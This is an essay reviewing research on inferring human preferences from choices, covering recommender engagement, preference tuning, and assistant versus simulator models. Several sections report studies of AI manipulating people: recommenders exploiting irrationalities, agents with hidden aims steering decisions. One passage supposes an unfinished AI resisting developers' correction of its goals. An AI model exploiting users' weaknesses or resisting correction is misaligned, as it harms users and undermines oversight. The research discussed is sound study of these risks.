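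More engagement can make users worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that wants to help its users but sees only how much they use it. The users' choices in the moment conflict with what they want. Some have long sessions but get very little out of them, and a series of changes can raise engagement steadily until people abruptly quit. Whether an increase in engagement helps users depends on how the content has changed, which the engagement figure alone does not show. An experiment cited by Morewedge and colleagues offers some support outside the model. It paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, participants used the site 22% less and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

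Experts' decisions have the same weakness when used as training data. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. An algorithm that learns to predict their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made when tired, and developers typically don't record how long the doctor had been working. Baseball umpires call a strike zone that is shorter and wider than the rectangle in the rule book, so a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the wrong shape. Umpires' calls can at least be checked against the rule book, but there is no such standard for how many Doritos a person wants.

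### Working back from choices to wants

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the designer to a submarine commander using sonar. The commander receives only the times at which echoes return and needs physics to convert them into distances. The designer likewise needs a psychological theory to infer what users want from their clicks. More clicks help predict the next click, but they don't supply that theory.

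One remedy is to compare quick behaviour with slow behaviour. If people often click on a kind of article but rarely read to the end or comment, the clicks probably reflect impulse. Another is to ask a small sample of users what they regret, find out which recorded features correlate with regret, and apply the result to everyone else. A survey might find that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and that 18-year-old athletes mostly don't, and a pantry could apply that rule to owners who weren't surveyed.

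Search engine research has had modest success with this problem. People click on the top results partly because they are at the top. Researchers measured this tendency with eye-tracking and used the measurements to improve the rankings, without working out everything a searcher had in mind. Beyond such cases, Kleinberg and colleagues say they know of no formal technique that combines psychology and machine learning to solve the problem.

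One objection is that deliberate choice is itself a debatable standard. A watch list may show what people wish they enjoyed as much as what they do enjoy, and someone who streams a silly comedy after a long day may have nothing to regret. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can measure true preferences, and that practised, automatic responses are sometimes better than deliberate ones. Some apparent errors may also be a sensible use of limited time and attention. Designers can't simply ask people what they prefer, because people often can't explain their own preferences. Morewedge and colleagues, who make this point, would combine what people say with what they do.

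### Gorman and Armstrong's case against teaching biases

To infer what people want from their flawed choices, an AI needs a detailed account of the flaws. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, think it is dangerous to give an AI this knowledge. In their model, *R* (what a person wants) and *p* (how the person turns wants into actions, including any irrationality) together determine π (what the person does). Behaviour alone does not reveal *R* or *p*, so a developer has to add assumptions, for instance that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

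They start from the premise that an AI has to know *R* to serve people. But knowing π gives an AI power, because if it can predict how people will react, it can also steer them. Learning about either *R* or *p* reveals a good deal of π, so the AI gains some power over people whichever it learns about.

If a system with aims of its own knows only what people want, it has to offer them something they want in exchange for their cooperation. If it knows only their irrationalities, it has nothing to offer and can get its way only by exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that *R* is the safest thing for such a system to know, π is worse and *p* is the worst.

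They apply this to two kinds of AI. The first is unfinished, and may try to stop its developers from correcting its goals further if it becomes powerful too early. The second, such as a recommender system, has limited means and goals that differ from its users'. For both, they want the AI to learn values directly instead of first learning biases, then deducing values from behaviour. In his short summary, *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (2022), Armstrong specifies that the AI should learn preferences labelled as preferences instead of biases labelled as biases.

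Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the argument with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get the user to watch to the end. Every video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. If $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weak spots, then

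$$P(\text{user watches to the end})=e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$$

The user gets a benefit of $10-100\Delta_R^2$ from watching, where zero is the value of doing something else. Tricks make the user more likely to watch but don't increase the benefit.

Suppose one video has $\Delta_R^2=0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2=0.60$. The user would gain 5 from it but has a 52% chance of finishing it. A second video has $\Delta_R^2=0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2=0.10$. The user would lose 5 from it but has a 78% chance of finishing it. A recommender that maximizes completed videos will pick the second.

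In simulations with 150 users, a recommender that knew users' preferences and irrationalities got them to finish about 77% of its videos but left them worse off, with an average benefit of about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video the user would like best, users finished only about 46% of its videos, but the average benefit was about +3. The recommenders that aimed for completed videos but started with less knowledge also harmed users. The one that knew only preferences did the least harm at first, but the harm grew as it learned users' irrationalities from what they watched. The one that knew only irrationalities was most exploitative at the start and then improved somewhat.

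These results support the claim that knowledge of biases does more harm at the start, but the recommender's goal seems to matter more. In this model, changing the goal prevents the harm that withholding information about biases only delays. Every system optimized for completed videos drifted towards −2.4, whatever information it had on the first day. The system optimized for the user's benefit would have picked the same videos even with complete information about the user's weaknesses.

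The simulation also supplies labelled preferences, which developers don't have. Gorman and Armstrong themselves call stated preferences inadequate because people often don't say what they really want, and they criticize revealed preferences for assuming that people are rational. So it's unclear what an AI would learn values from "directly".

Gorman and Armstrong also fear that a system could hold a lot of data about people without understanding it, and then gain power over them suddenly once it did. This concern applies to any large store of choice records. In one version of their simulation, the recommender learned one of the user's ten traits whenever the user rejected a video, and it soon did about as well as the one with complete information.

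### Steering people with a model of their choices

Real people can be exploited in this way. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a game in which people repeatedly choose between two squares and see a smiling face if they win. They first trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people, then trained a second system, by trial and error, to steer that network towards one of the squares. Before each choice, the second system set whether each square would win, but it had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square over the whole game.

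When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70% of the time, although the two squares had equal numbers of wins. The system assigned wins to the target when people were likely to choose it, and used up the other square's wins when people were unlikely to notice. Simulations suggest that these tactics were specific to people, because the same system would have reached only about 55% against a standard learning algorithm.

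Dezfouli and colleagues also applied the method to a game in which an investor sends money to a partner, the money triples, and the partner decides how much to return. They trained one artificial partner to earn as much as possible and another to equalise earnings. The second left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the first or one that acted at random. A model of how people choose can therefore be used to treat them fairly, which again suggests that the goal it is used for matters more than the knowledge it contains.

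An AI may not need choice records to manipulate people. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help, another had a hidden aim, and the third had a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics. The manipulation had significant effects, and the researchers concluded that sophisticated tactics were not needed. Ordinary training text also contains a great deal about human weaknesses, so leaving out choice data would probably remove only a small part of the danger.

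### Empirical and prescriptive alignment

Rodemann and colleagues, in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, reject observed behaviour as a target for training. They define alignment as any process that changes a model's parameters θ with an eye to the distance

$$\lVert f(\theta)-g(\omega)\rVert$$

where ω is the target, and *f* and *g* put the model and the target on a common scale so that they can be compared. Usually the process tries to make the distance as small as possible. Alignment is empirical if ω consists of observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if ω follows from axioms that someone has fixed in advance.

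A model offered a choice between 3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000 might take the gamble half the time, so that *f*(θ) is 0.50. If the target is what Kahneman and Tversky's respondents did, *g*(ω) is 0.20 and the distance is 0.30. If the target is the rule "maximise expected value", *g*(ω) is 1 and the distance is 0.50. From this starting point, training that reduces one distance will increase the other.

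Rodemann and colleagues also distinguish forward alignment, done before a model is deployed, from backward alignment, done during or after deployment. Together, the two distinctions give four combinations, and they oppose only one.

| | Empirical: observed behaviour | Prescriptive: axioms set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Against. Examples: reinforcement learning from preference labels, direct preference optimization | For. Examples: written principles, rewards based on fixed rules |
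| Backward | For. Example: people inspect explanations of a model's decisions and correct it | For. Examples: explicit rules for a system in use, the method for picking each word |

They single out forward empirical alignment because it mixes the flaws of human data into the model during training, and those flaws are then hard to separate from the rest of what the model has learned.

Their case for axioms is that people are fairly good at saying which rules are rational and rather bad at following them. Transitivity, for instance, requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. People accept the rule and still break it, especially when they face many options. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment offers some support, since wanting to follow an axiom evidently did not help people follow it. Across six axioms, participants who wanted their choices made for them according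 to an axiom violated it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who preferred to choose for themselves, a difference that could be due to chance.

A developer could enforce transitivity while collecting the data. Once a person had preferred A to B and B to C, the program would record A over C without asking about that pair. This would guarantee a consistent ranking, but it would miss cases where the person would have picked C over A for a reason they would defend.

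In some areas, human examples clearly hold a system back. Rodemann and colleagues cite AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go partly from human games and was weaker than its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used none. However, most of the choices people bring to an assistant have no equivalent of Go's rules for determining who has won.

### Why more data does not remove the bias

Rodemann and colleagues take most of their list of statistical problems from survey research. Researchers may recruit from the wrong population, and the people who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree. A click or a questionnaire answer may be a poor measure of what the researchers want to study. People skip sensitive questions, and those who do answer tend to agree with statements or favour the first or last option on a list. Datasets also leave out things that influence decisions, such as private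 circumstances, so an analyst may exaggerate the effect of age or sex because those are in the records.

A larger sample reduces only random sampling error. Suppose a study estimates the share of people who would take some gamble. If *s* is the true share among the kind of people who join such studies, *b* is the gap between *s* and the share in the whole population, and *n* is the number of participants, then

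$$\text{average squared error}=b^2+\frac{s(1-s)}{n}$$

Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. If 60% of the people who join studies would take the gamble but only 50% of the public would, *b* is 0.10. The estimate is typically within about 5 points of 60% with 100 participants and within about 0.05 points with a million, but a million participants still leave it 10 points too high for the public. Psych-101 could have this problem despite its size, because most of its participants were Western and educated. Even with a perfect sample, a designer would not know whether people wanted what they chose. Morewedge and colleagues note that algorithms trained on an entire population also fail.

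Two further problems come from the way developers use the data. If they select a target and train a model on the same observations, they may fit quirks of that sample. People also change in response to the systems that learn from them. Someone who has read chatbot answers for a year may judge the next answer by what they have come to expect from the earlier ones.

Statisticians can correct many of these biases, but only by making assumptions, such as that no unrecorded factor affects the result. Rodemann and colleagues count such assumptions as prescriptive and ask researchers to state them openly. Stating them is good advice, but counting them as prescriptive blurs the distinction Rodemann and colleagues draw, because any careful study of human choices is then partly prescriptive.

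### A test on generated text

The case study concerns decoding, the rule a language model uses to pick each next word from its calculated probabilities. It compared two rules, contrastive search and DoubleExp, on GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. MAUVE, an empirical score, measures how closely a batch of generated texts resembles human writing. QText, a prescriptive score, rewards text that follows plausibly from the prompt and does not repeat itself. Human raters then compared the texts. In the last two rows of the table, a tie counts as half a vote for each rule.

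| Measure | Contrastive search | DoubleExp |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| QText | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Raters' preference for coherence | 66% | 34% |
| Raters' preference for fluency | 59% | 41% |

The raters agreed with the prescriptive score, although they saw no difference in fluency in 62% of cases. A developer who chose the rule whose output looked most like human writing would have got text that people liked less.

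The study shows that resemblance to human writing is a poor guide to what readers like, which is a narrower claim than the one against observed behaviour. Rodemann and colleagues used human judgements to decide which score was right, and those judgements are observed behaviour too. QText also depends on human writing, because it measures plausibility with another language model that learned from what people wrote. The result fits the difference between choosing and rating, since people don't always write the kind of text they would rate as better.

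Another experiment shows the danger of fitting a quirk. MAUVE requires texts of equal length, so researchers cut long ones and discard short ones. On Wikipedia passages, an adaptive version of contrastive search beat the original by 10.9 points when texts were cut to 160 tokens (words or pieces of words), but lost by 6.1 points when they were cut to 192.

### Where the axioms come from

People also choose axioms, and their support for an axiom depends on how researchers present it. Rodemann and colleagues say that axioms with broad social support are easy to find, but that claim needs data. One example is branch independence, the rule that if two lotteries share an outcome with the same probability, replacing that outcome with another in both should not change which lottery is better. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, 82% of participants wanted this rule to choose for them, compared with 40%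 in the experiment by Herweg and colleagues. Herweg and colleagues left out the deliberately implausible rules that appeared beside the axioms in the earlier study, and they called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". They also explained the rules differently and recruited different students, so the wording may not account for the whole drop. Still, a developer who picks axioms by popular support will face the measurement problems that Rodemann and colleagues find in choice data.

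A person may also understand a standard and reject it. Herweg and colleagues asked people to choose between these two lotteries, with prizes in euros.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Each lottery has a 20% chance of paying 30. The first has a 42% chance of paying 9 and the second has a 38% chance, so by the ordinary standard the first is better. But in the last column, someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid 30. A person who hates that regret might knowingly pick the second. In an older experiment with prizes a third as large, in pounds, 42% of 90 people picked the second.

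When Herweg and colleagues let participants reconsider their choices, violations of this standard were intentional about as often as they were mistakes. For transitivity, which Rodemann and colleagues use as their main example, intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes. The participants were mostly students choosing between small lotteries, but the result is evidence against treating every intransitive choice as a mistake that an AI should correct.

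Axioms can also leave a choice undetermined. Independence, for instance, allows both caution and boldness in the common ratio problems, so a prescriptive developer still has to learn the user's attitude to risk or decide it for them. Principles can conflict, too. An assistant that should both respect a patient's wishes and protect the patient's health needs another way to decide what to do if the patient refuses treatment.

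Conflicts get worse when a developer combines many people's preferences. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A model trained on majority choices would learn this cycle, which none of them endorses. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings can always avoid such inconsistency while meeting a few mild fairness conditions. Rodemann and colleagues suggest bringing in considerations other than the rankings, which may work, but someone has to decide which considerations count.

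Leaving out human errors still produces a model that makes errors. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* describes language models that had to pay for information before making a choice. Some decided without looking at any, and others spent heavily to uncover whole rows or columns. The effects of nudges, such as defaults and recommendations, differed systematically between the models and people. Examples of more human-like searching made some models' searches less extreme but did little to weaken the nudges.

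### Whether preference labels escape the charge

Rodemann and colleagues also apply their criticism to standard preference tuning, which they list as forward empirical alignment. Most of it applies. Raters are a sample and may differ from users. They may favour the first answer they read, and the record rarely shows why they preferred one answer. Reading earlier chatbot answers may also have changed their taste. The reward model then adds a layer that is hard to inspect.

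Raters' labels are somewhat less likely to reflect impulse, because a rater who compares two answers under written guidelines acts more deliberately than someone scrolling through a feed. The guidelines also already partly prescribe how raters should choose. But raters get tired, as radiologists do, and someone investing their own money has a stronger reason than a rater to check a fluent answer that recommends a bad investment.

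The statistical argument therefore gives developers little reason to prefer labels to choice records. If it is sound, it supports using written principles instead of either. Rodemann and colleagues take a slightly weaker position. They acknowledge that preference tuning has let smaller models outperform larger ones at lower cost, and they advise against forward empirical alignment "unless strictly necessary".

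Kleinberg and colleagues' remedy for social media could also be tried on labels. A developer could ask some raters to spend much longer on a small sample of answers, check where their judgments differ from the quick ones, and use the differences to correct the remaining labels.

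## The view that assistants and simulators need different targets

Giving raters more time might bring their labels closer to what people want on reflection, but it would also make the labels less like ordinary choices. Liu and colleagues propose training a separate model for each purpose, one aligned with human expectations and the other with human behaviour. The first should avoid habits such as accepting a worse answer to save effort, while the second should reproduce them because it simulates people.

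### Predicting choices between gambles

The proposal came from experiments on models from 2024. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of the 13,006 gambling problems in choices13k, leaving out those that hid some probabilities or gave no feedback. At least 15 people had answered each problem. The models had to predict what one person would choose, predict how many people would choose each option, or choose as if they were participants. They either answered at once or reasoned step by step first.

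The table shows the results for predicting one person's choice. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Model | With people's choices, answering at once | With people's choices, after reasoning | With higher expected value, answering at once | With higher expected value, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
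| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 0.58 | Not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's own choices correlated at 0.48 with the higher expected value. The squared errors published with these figures imply that GPT-4o, after reasoning, predicted the option with the higher expected value in about 97% of problems, whereas most people chose it in about 74%. When asked to choose for itself, GPT-4o followed expected value almost as closely as its predictions did. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to human choices than its predictions for humans were.

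Quick answers were no more like human choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's quick answers, and the best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes took probabilities at face value and sometimes ignored them.

Reasoning raised the correlation with people's choices for all four models tested with and without it, but increased the squared error for three of them. After reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, so each predicted share was either 0% or 100%. If 65% of people take an option, predicting that everyone will take it has a squared error of 0.12, while predicting an even split has an error of 0.02.

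Two details of the test probably widened the gap between models and people. The prompt described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which comes close to telling the model to calculate expected value. It also gave the payment rule, under which participants received a tenth of their reward as a bonus, or nothing if the reward was negative. Suppose the choice was between nothing for sure and a gamble with even chances of winning $10 and losing $12. The gamble has an expected value of −$1, but under this rule it adds 50 cents to the average bonus. A participant who took it would have maximised their expected pay but still counted as departing from the rational standard. The payment rule can only affect problems with possible losses, so it can't explain the whole gap.

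### Inferring what someone likes

The second part of the study asked models to reason in the other direction, from people's choices to what they want. It used an experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in which participants saw 47 decisions by another person. In each one, the person had picked a group of items that included a target item, X. Participants ranked the decisions by how strongly each suggested that the person liked X.

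Psychologists usually model such inferences with Bayes' rule:

$$p(u\mid c)\propto p(c\mid u)\,p(u)$$

Here *u* stands for the values the person puts on the items and *c* for the observed choice. The softmax rule usually gives $p(c\mid u)$. As a made-up example, suppose each item is a candy worth 1 or 2 to the person, with equal probability, and β is 1. Before seeing any choice, an observer gives a 50% chance that candy X is worth 2. This rises to 62% if the person takes X over candy A. It rises further, to 68%, if they take X over A and B together, because they gave up more.

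The experiment also had a version with electric shocks. If each shock has a value of −1 or −2, choosing X over A raises the chance that X is the −1 shock to 62%. Choosing X over A and B together raises it only to 55%, since almost anyone would prefer one shock to two.

People's rankings of the candy decisions correlated at 0.98 with a calculation of this type. GPT-4o compared the decisions in 1,081 pairs, and when it reasoned first, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for candy and 0.87 for shocks. These correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51 when it answered at once. In the shock version, GPT-4o's rankings were closer to people's than to any of the rational calculations, so it may also use some of the same shortcuts as people. The models' training data could have included descriptions of the original experiment, but Liu and colleagues shuffled the items and changed the format, which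 they think kept the models from benefiting.

### Why the two results fit together

GPT-4o was poor at predicting people's choices but very good at interpreting those choices as other people do. Both results make sense if people expect one another to be more rational than they are. For example, someone who sees a stranger give up two candies for one will assume that the stranger likes that one candy, and is unlikely to suspect a mistake. Liu and colleagues think this also explains why models can seem human in conversation without choosing as humans do, since readers compare the model with their idea of how people behave.

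Similar evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared language models' and human raters' predictions of how people would respond to a digital health programme. The models did about as well as the raters, and both sets of predictions differed from what people actually did. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the people described.

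The weak point is that Liu and colleagues never asked people to predict others' choices in the 9,831 gambles. They rely on an experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), who found that where people are cautious themselves, they expect others to be cautious too, but less so. GPT-4o's predictions after reasoning allowed for almost no caution, so they may have been much more rational than people's expectations are.

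This is also a problem for the proposal. In Kahneman and Tversky's first problem, 80% of people took the sure 3,000. Suppose people guessed that this share was 65%. A model trained to match their guesses would learn a weaker version of the human pattern, but Liu and colleagues want the assistant to lose such patterns.

People also want different things from an adviser than they expect of a stranger. Someone may correctly expect most people to take a sure payment over a gamble and still want an adviser to point out that the gamble pays more on average. Only what people want from an adviser is a sensible target for an assistant, and neither part of the study measured it. This objection doesn't undermine the case for training assistants and simulators on different targets, but "human expectations" is too vague a description of what an assistant should learn.

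### Which training favours which target

Liu and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on written demonstrations, may pull it towards human behaviour, while preference labels may reflect what raters expect from a chatbot.

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by measuring one model against human choices after each training stage. Binz and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned, reasoning and vision models, but did not separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) calls the effect of the individual stages unclear and attributes this to a lack of open models saved at each stage. It uses OLMo, which is available at four stages, to study how closely models' representations resemble people's, but not whether models and people make similar choices.

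The hypothesis also seems doubtful because a person paid to write an example answer is trying to write what a good assistant would say, which may be just as far from everyday behaviour as a rater's judgements are. Whose words a model imitates could matter more than the training method. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM, a model trained on the users' side of real chatbot conversations. On conversations from a separate dataset, UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an instruction-tuned Llama model of the same size. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. Both models had learned partly by imitating text, but only UserLM had learned specifically from the messages of people asking for help.

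Naous and colleagues also found that a base model was a better starting point for UserLM than an instruction-tuned one. They concluded that base models can be trained towards either the assistant or the user role, which supports separating the two early in training.

### What newer models do

No one seems to have fully replicated the study on 2026 models, but several experiments cover parts of it, mostly the models' own choices. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) offered models a choice between a gamble and a sure amount. The table shows how often they gambled when the gamble had the higher expected value and when the sure amount did.

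| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 6% | 26% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 9% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 11% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 54% | 57% |

The first four models follow expected value much more closely than GPT-4o-mini, the oldest in the table. They are also somewhat cautious, usually taking the sure amount when the two options are worth the same. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) fitted a four-parameter version of prospect theory to risky choices. In one comparison, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the choices of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and at 0.79 with people's.

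Models' choices are less consistent when a simple calculation can't settle them. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical need. Neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced the effect. An assistant may therefore be swayed by framing, as people are, even without training on choice data.

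*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen comparisons of models and people in games and found that the models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to game-theoretic equilibrium. None of this shows how well the newer models predict people, and prediction is the part of Liu and colleagues' study that matters most for an assistant.

### Whether a less human model understands people less

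Training that removes human habits from a model's own choices might also make the model worse at predicting those habits in others. For example, an assistant that never puts things off might not foresee that its user will. People often predict others by imagining themselves in the same position, and a model might do something similar. However, it is possible to understand a habit without having it, as when a doctor who always takes her own pills learns how patients forget theirs.

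In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o followed expected value both when choosing and when predicting. But both prompts contained the same instruction to maximise dollars, so the result does not show that one behaviour caused the other.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, stress that playing and predicting are different abilities, and they tested only prediction. On 1,001 choices between lotteries, post-trained models beat their base versions at predicting people's choices by 2.2 wins to 1. This counts against the view that assistant training always makes a model worse at predicting human choices. Liu and colleagues also used gambles, but in games with several rounds, the base models predicted people better.

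*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) measured separately how well models did a set of tasks and how well they predicted people's choices on the same tasks. The open models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In one task, players sort cards by a hidden rule that changes from time to time. Nox sorted the most cards correctly, 32%, but predicted people's choices worse than a uniform guess would. Minitaur, which was trained on human choices from Psych-101, predicted people best. But when every model had to take its most probable option, Minitaur also sorted best, so part of the difference between the two rankings came from how Hou extracted the models' choices.

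In another task, people choose repeatedly between two options and should explore more when they have more choices left. Nox was the best of the open models at both earning rewards and predicting people's choices. Results from a third task pointed the other way, but Hou had removed a cost that the human participants faced, so good play differed between models and people.

Hou tests whether models that act well also predict well, but does not directly measure whether models that act like people predict well. The most interesting result for current assistants comes from Haiku, a general model in Anthropic's Claude 5.5 series, which Hou ran on only some tasks. In the two-option task, Haiku predicted people slightly better than every other model, including Minitaur, and better than a psychological model fitted to human data. In two language tasks, it was far too confident, giving zero probability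 to answers that some people chose. One such answer makes the score infinitely bad under negative log-likelihood.

General ability complicates any comparison between models. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers. It scored each model from 0, for a uniform guess, to 100, for a perfect match with the spread of human answers. Across eight models, this score correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. So compared with an older assistant, a newer one may choose less like people and still predict them better, because it has greater general ability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored only 40.8. Allowing it more reasoning lowered this slightly, to 39.5. Models did worse on choices such as those in choices13k than on opinion surveys.

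A better test would start with identical copies of one model. Researchers could train some copies to choose between gambles as people do and others to take the higher expected value, without training any of them to predict. All the copies would then predict the choices of new people, in gambles and in unrelated tasks, and infer what those people wanted. If the second group predicted just as well, a model could stop making human errors and still understand them. If the second group predicted worse, the researchers would need to check that the training had not simply damaged its general knowledge. Finally, they would build an assistant from each copy and see which helped real users more.

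### Training an assistant against a simulated user

An assistant must predict how its user will act, so the two jobs in Liu and colleagues' proposal overlap, but separate models can still do them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to train an assistant. They made two simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model, telling one to play a user and training the other on real users' messages to chatbots. Identical copies of a smaller model then learned by trial and error, each in conversation with one of the simulators. Judge models scored the conversations. They were given the user's goal, which the assistant had to work out.

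The researchers then asked 283 people to do writing tasks with two assistants side by side and pick the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the realistic simulator won 58% of comparisons against the original model. The one trained with the role-playing simulator won 51%, which could have been chance. The first assistant beat the second in 57% of direct comparisons.

Models role-playing as users were too cooperative, so the assistant got little practice with vague or awkward requests. Using a more capable model to play the user did not significantly improve the assistant's performance on a benchmark of real requests, but enlarging the simulator trained on real text did. For maths and coding, the choice of simulator made no significant difference, perhaps because success in those tasks depends less on understanding the user.

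This is good evidence for keeping the two models separate. The assistant improved by practising with a model that behaved like a user, without having to behave like one itself. However, the experiment used conversations instead of recorded choices, and the assistants had only 3 billion parameters. It also measured success by which reply people preferred at the time, so it doesn't show that the assistant served their longer-term interests.

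Realistic simulators can also expose weaknesses in assistants. When Naous and colleagues replaced a role-playing GPT-4o with UserLM as the simulated user, a GPT-4o assistant's score on coding and maths problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They also found that models that were better assistants were worse at simulating users, as one would expect from Liu and colleagues' proposal.

### One model that switches between the jobs

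Running two models costs more than running one, so a developer might prefer a single model that advises by default and simulates on request. The simplest way would be to request the simulation in the prompt. Liu and colleagues did this by asking models what a person would choose, and adding a demographic profile of the person did not change their results. Shapira and colleagues found that in repeated games, prompting models to predict human behaviour did not close the gap with base models.

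Other methods can change how a model chooses. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models choose more rationally with thinking switched on, and that steering them towards emotions such as fear makes them less rational. But a model steered towards fear is not necessarily a faithful simulator, because it may make errors that people don't.

Adapters like Centaur's seem more promising. A developer could load the adapter to predict a user's choices and remove it before the model gives advice. Such adapters are small, so storing one would take much less space than storing a second large model. However, Centaur's adapter was trained on a base model and might not work as well on a finished assistant.

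Even a reliable switch between assisting and simulating would need to respond to more than the user's wording. Someone deciding how to save for retirement may ask "What do most people do?" when they want advice. A good answer also has to combine advice with a prediction of the user's behavior, because the best plan on paper is no use if the user will abandon it after three months.

A model giving advice could state its prediction as a forecast instead of role-playing. Hu and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models matched human answers better when they wrote out percentages than when researchers read the probabilities directly from the model. In an older experiment by Liu and colleagues, asking for percentages weakened the link between the predictions and expected value but did not make the predictions more accurate.

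A developer could check such a model with the first of Kahneman and Tversky's problems. The model should predict that about 80% of their respondents took the sure 3,000. If a user asks for advice on the same choice, it should find out how much the user needs the money, and its recommendation should be the same whether or not it has just made that prediction.

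## Do choices tell a model more than instructions do?

An assistant that advises on gambles needs to know how its user feels about risk. It can ask the user or look at the user's past choices. Ellis and Huang compared these two sources in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each person gave both kinds of information, and two copies of the same language model then tried to predict that person's later choices.

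### How the experiment worked

Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They could see each lottery's average payment, how much the payment varied, the smallest and largest payments, and the chance of getting the largest. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf. They had to spend at least a minute on this and could look back at their earlier choices. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs themselves. Ellis and Huang did not tell them that these choices would serve as the benchmark, because people might then have chosen to match their instructions.

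Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. One received the person's 13 earlier choices and the other received the written instructions.

Participants got $5 for finishing and a bonus from one lottery. To set the bonus, the computer drew one of four sets of 13 decisions, then one decision from that set. The first set contained the participant's own choices from the second round. The others contained the decisions of the agent that saw the choices, the agent that saw the instructions, and whichever of the two the participant had picked to act for them. Careless instructions could therefore lower a participant's bonus.

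Each round had two easy pairs of lotteries, in which one was plainly better or had a much higher average payment. Five pairs were hard, with closer averages and usually more possible outcomes. The other six tested for the common ratio effect and for the related common consequence effect, in which people reverse their choice when an outcome shared by both options changes.

| Information about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
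|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, with an expected utility formula in place of Claude | 75% |

Two choices from the hard pairs, or two from the pairs that tested for violations, were enough to match the written instructions. The results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with GPT-5.4.

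### How much three points matter

The gap between 74% and 71% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about one more correct prediction in every 30 choices, which a user would hardly notice. Some of the extra errors would also matter very little, since a wrong guess between two nearly equal lotteries lowers the score as much as a wrong guess between a good one and a bad one.

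With no information about the person, Claude was already right 65% of the time. Instructions improved on that by six points and choices by nine, so the gap between them looks larger relative to how little either added. The result with two choices may matter more in practice, because answering two well-chosen questions is easier than writing a paragraph about one's attitude to risk.

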